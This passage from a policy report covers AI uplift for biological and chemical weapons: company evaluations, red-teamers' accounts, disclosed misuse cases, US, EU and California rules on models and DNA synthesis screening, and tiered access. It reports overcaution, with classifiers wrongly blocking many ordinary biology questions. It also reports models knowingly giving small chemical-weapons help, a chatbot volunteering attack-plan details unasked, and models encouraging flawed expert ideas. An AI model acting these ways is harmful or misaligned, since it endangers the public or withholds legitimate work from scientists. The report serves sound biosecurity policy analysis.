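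Evidence about what people can do with the newest models comes largely from the companies that sell them. Anthropic assesses known chemical and biological weapons separately from novel ones, which roughly matches the earlier distinction between help for novices and help for experts. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons.

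Earlier tests of Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models suggest why such a judgement is difficult. According to Hindustan Times, experts with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better protocols with the models than experts who had only the internet. Yet every protocol contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas that experts proposed. Experts are better able than novices to notice such faults, which is one reason to expect improved models to help experts more.

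Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that its own models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons when they were operating a computer. This is evidence that the models don't always refuse, but it doesn't establish whether the help would bring anyone closer to a weapon.

Reflection, a smaller developer, ran a small trial with novices before releasing its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, participants wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, another company's model. Plans written with Beam scored lower, but Reflection noted that the difference was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The trial can indicate whether Beam adds to the risk already posed by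 Kimi K3, but not how much either model helps novices beyond what they could find on the internet.

Genome-design models, which are trained on genetic sequences rather than ordinary text, are mainly tools for experts. Ozkan (2026) reported in *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute synthesised nearly 300 genomes designed with two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, and obtained 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

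### The red-teamers' accounts of April 2026

In April 2026 biosecurity specialists who test chatbots for AI companies described some of their results to the New York Times. SFist summarised their accounts in *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that one chatbot had described how to make a known pathogen more dangerous and had given parts of an attack plan without being asked. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. The company added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, said that some chatbots had combined scientific detail with advice on strategy.

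Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, but acknowledged remaining risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards. Their reply is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI itself had treated help with obscure public information as a risk in 2023. A chatbot that raises points its user has overlooked might also help a novice who does not know what to ask.

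But the specialists' accounts do not establish uplift either. They describe selected conversations, with no comparison group and no test of whether the plans would work. In the wet-lab trial, many answers "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Joe Torres, one of its authors. Even experts such as Relman and Esvelt cannot confirm that a long plan would work by reading it alone.

### Suspected misuse

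Cases of suspected misuse could in principle show what people with harmful intentions gain from chatbots, which trials with volunteers cannot. One such case is an alleged plot in India involving ricin, a poison. The allegation alone does not establish whether anyone had made a usable weapon or whether a chatbot helped.

Anthropic disclosed more cases on 10 September 2026, when it said that it had disrupted harmful uses of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. These included cyberattacks, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Five of the case studies in its 154-page report concerned dual-use biological research, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

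The headlines overstated the evidence. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted Anthropic's more careful wording, that people had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The same biological research may also support a vaccine or a doctoral thesis. That wording does not establish, in any of the five cases, that the user wanted a weapon or was close to having one, or that Claude gave any uplift. A company may be right to ban an account on suspicion even if it cannot settle any of these points.

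Fox Business described the users as researchers. If they already had scientific training, the cases fit the view of Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, that AI mainly amplifies existing expertise. Five cases are too few to confirm this view. WDBO reported that they were among the "most notable and novel" activity Anthropic had found, so they were not chosen to be representative. A company looking for biological misuse may also notice a trained scientist's detailed questions more easily than a beginner's vague ones.

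None of the misuse in the five cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. The company said people used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) noted that the only case with a Fable or Mythos-class model concerned distillation, the copying of one model's abilities into another. This could mean that the stronger safeguards on the newer models worked, that fewer people had access to them, or that Anthropic had not yet detected their misuse.

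## Rules for models and for synthetic DNA since 2023

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibit member states from making these weapons and require them to stop anyone on their territory from doing so. The measures adopted since 2023 apply earlier, while someone is still gathering what they need to make a weapon. Some cover AI models, and so mainly affect access to knowledge (K in the earlier formula), while others cover synthetic DNA, and so affect access to materials (M).

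### International statements in 2023

The UK government's *Frontier AI* was a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It gave chemical synthesis as one example of work that AI agents could already support, by searching the web and writing code for robotic equipment. The paper acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated, and concluded that more research was needed. It imposed no duties, and the government did not present it as official policy.

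At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Japan, issued the Bletchley Declaration. They expressed particular concern about misuse of AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed to work together to identify such risks. The declaration is a political statement, so no country can enforce it against another.

The G7 countries had been more specific two days earlier, in a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan led while it held the G7 presidency in 2023. It was produced three months after JST listed weapons proliferation among its concerns. The code calls on companies to identify, evaluate and reduce risks, including CBRN risks, before and after release. It describes the danger as AI lowering the barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons, including for non-state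 groups. The code remains voluntary. Since February 2025 companies have been able to publish reports through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development on how they apply it, but they are not required to.

### Rules on models

The first binding rule came in US President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies developing the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their red-teaming. One of the dangers it named was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. Until officials settled on a better definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models can be powerful in their field even when they are small.

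The order did not prevent a company from releasing a model that did badly in the tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and the reporting duty lapsed.

In the European Union, the AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Signatories agree to always treat CBRN attacks and accidents as a systemic risk. They must consider both whether a model could make access easier for malicious actors and whether it could increase the harm they could do, which covers help for novices and for experts. They must also test their models, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and explain their safeguards to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models was scheduled to begin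 in August 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

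The California law excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. This exclusion resembles the test of uplift, but it is hard to apply to a model that finds obscure public material and explains it to a beginner.

Both the EU code and the California law leave companies to decide, at least initially, how much danger is acceptable. Their main effect is to let regulators check whether companies keep commitments like those behind the precautionary decisions of 2025.

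Some people want governments to go further. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory testing for risks that include biological weapons, and for a legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. In September, after Anthropic disclosed the suspected misuse of Claude, Representative Greg Casar called on Congress to ban uses of AI such as creating biological or nuclear weapons, Common Dreams reported. Casar complained that the country was relying on companies to block such uses voluntarily, which is close to true of federal law but less so of California's. Banning the use alone would change little for people making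 such weapons, because they are already breaking the law. A ban would matter more if it also placed duties on the company supplying the model.

### Rules on synthetic DNA

Screening of DNA orders predates AI chatbots. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 showed that DNA synthesis was dual-use, and private organisations had developed screening software for voluntary use by the mid-2000s. The US health department issued its first comprehensive guidance in 2010.

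Synthesis screening has two main checks. The seller compares the requested sequence with known "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. The seller also verifies who the customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose. An order that raises concern needs closer review, and the seller may refuse or report it. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the health department's preparedness agency (ASPR), also recommends that sellers and customers keep records when sequences of concern change hands. It recommends that makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in the user's own laboratory, build in similar checks.

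Biden's AI order made this guidance a condition of federal funding. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the framework, anyone receiving federal funds for life-science research could buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers could choose their own screening software and largely vouched for their own compliance.

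The framework only briefly outlasted the order that created it. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order on biological research that told officials to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The aim hardly changed. Trump's order, as quoted by EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, calls for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same three adjectives that OSTP had used under Biden. The main addition was enforcement. ARI (2025), an American advocacy group, argued that Congress should write screening into law, because requirements that change with each administration give suppliers little reason to invest in meeting them. The replacement arrived 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order, which supports ARI's argument.

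During the wait, the heads of some of the AI companies whose models had raised the concern signed an open letter, dated 3 June 2026, calling on Congress to make DNA screening and record-keeping mandatory. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists life scientists, security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. The Foundation for American Innovation, a co-organiser, said in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The signatories argued that customers are less likely to misuse an order they know can be traced. AI companies have an interest in moving attention from models to materials, but DNA makers would bear much of the cost of the rule, so their support is stronger evidence that it is workable.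 Later that month, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether it planned tighter rules and what powers it needed from Congress.

The White House issued its *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 5 November 2026. Like the earlier rules, it applies only to recipients of federal life-science funding, but its requirements are stricter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) described the changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026).

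| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier screens | Largely the supplier's own word | Certification, with screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Conditions on their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report directly to federal authorities |

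Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy becomes binding on funding recipients in stages and takes full effect only in October 2027.

Biosecurity specialists gave the new US policy on synthetic DNA qualified praise, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a China Science Daily report based on an article in Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, one of the red-teamers who spoke to the New York Times in April, expected the policy to make misuse of DNA harder but found some of its key terms vague.

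Their largest complaint is that private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals have no duty to buy from a certified supplier. Suppliers that also serve publicly funded buyers may decide to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require it. She also noted that work on a pathogen can start without synthetic DNA.

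The 2026 policy also has a practical weakness, because NIST must write the standards, verify the screeners and test the suppliers, but only as funding allows. Endy doubted whether the money would arrive in time. If it does not, the policy could rely on trust much as the 2024 framework did.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law covering every supplier, whoever the customer is. Neither had passed by mid-November. The European Commission has proposed screening rules as part of wider biotechnology legislation, according to ARI (2026), and Britain and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026) argued in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. That incentive is weak for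 a supplier with no American customers.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use advanced AI to strengthen defences against biological threats (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times wrote that the lab is also meant to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, but the official announcement gives it no power over models or sellers of DNA.

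The UK government is contributing £100 million to an AI biosecurity lab. OpenAI has promised another £100 million and Anthropic up to £100 million, but the companies are providing credits and access to models rather than cash, according to Stan (2026) in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. Up to two-thirds of the headline £300 million is therefore in kind, at values the companies probably set themselves. Credits can pay for computer analysis but not for laboratory staff or vaccine trials. A separate £65 million will go towards countermeasures against pathogens. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reported this sum with the currency misprinted as euros.

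Such work would reduce the harm from an attack rather than the chance of one, and would also help in a natural epidemic. Gronvall similarly called for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness in her response to the American policy, whatever the origin of the next pandemic.

### Controlling models or controlling materials

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can check every request, tighten its safeguards quickly and close suspicious accounts. It can do none of this for copies of a model it has released openly, because anyone may download one and run it elsewhere. The EU and California rules can apply to developers of open models too, and the EU removes its usual exemptions for open release when a model poses systemic risk. These duties fall on the developer and may influence its decision to release a model, but they do not ensure that its classifiers run alongside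 the copies other people download.

Synthesis screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, an open model or a textbook. Its value does not depend on settling how much chatbots help, which the trials have left uncertain. But it does not protect against chemical weapons, and it depends on every seller screening orders.

Sentinel Bio, an organisation that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). As a rough calculation, if 80% did so and caught 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order placed with a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). Someone with harmful intentions may not choose at random, so the real protection could be lower. This is the best argument for a law that covers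 all sellers, since the few that don't screen matter more than their market share suggests.

AI may also make screening harder. Monrad and colleagues welcomed the November policy as a big step, but warned that many current screening methods need updating because of advances in AI and DNA assembly. They were willing to give screening less priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped. Google DeepMind has tried to connect the two kinds of control with SynthID Bio, which Hindustan Times reported on. This experimental watermark in the sequences of AI-designed proteins could help trace a protein to a participating model, but not to a model whose developer never added it.

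The earlier formula supports using both controls. With the same invented values, P was 0.06%. Halving K or M alone would reduce it to 0.03%, while halving both would reduce it to 0.015%. Each control also gives some protection if the other fails. According to Hindustan Times, RAND warned that no single safeguard would be enough and recommended combining limits on access with screening, detection of misuse and deterrence.

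### The cost to medical research

Both kinds of control can obstruct legitimate science, because the knowledge and materials are dual-use. For example, Hindustan Times reported that the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first blocked many ordinary biology questions, and that an update in August 2026 cut these mistaken blocks by about 85%. The improvement suggests that many of the blocks were avoidable, but the figure does not show whether the looser classifiers also let through more harmful requests.

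Rules on laboratory work have met the same objection. Some scientists feared that vague language and long reviews in a new US policy on dangerous pathogens would impede useful research, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favoured tighter control, thought officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. Rules on synthetic DNA should be less of a burden, since most orders contain nothing of concern, but Esvelt expected the November policy to create a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers.

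The usual reply is tiered access, in which the public gets a model with strict safeguards and scientists whose identity and work a company has checked get one that refuses less. Anthropic began to widen access for vetted life scientists in September 2026, and OpenAI supports vetted developers of pandemic defences through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wanted to go further and restrict the most capable biology tools to trusted researchers. He told The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), that the United States had to keep such models from researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, which he said were still developing biological weapons.

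Vetting may most delay researchers who already have the fewest resources, because a small company or a laboratory in a poor country cannot vouch for its staff as easily as a well-known university can. It can also miss people who have legitimate jobs but bad intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Tiered access is therefore better at keeping help from novices than at stopping a trusted expert.
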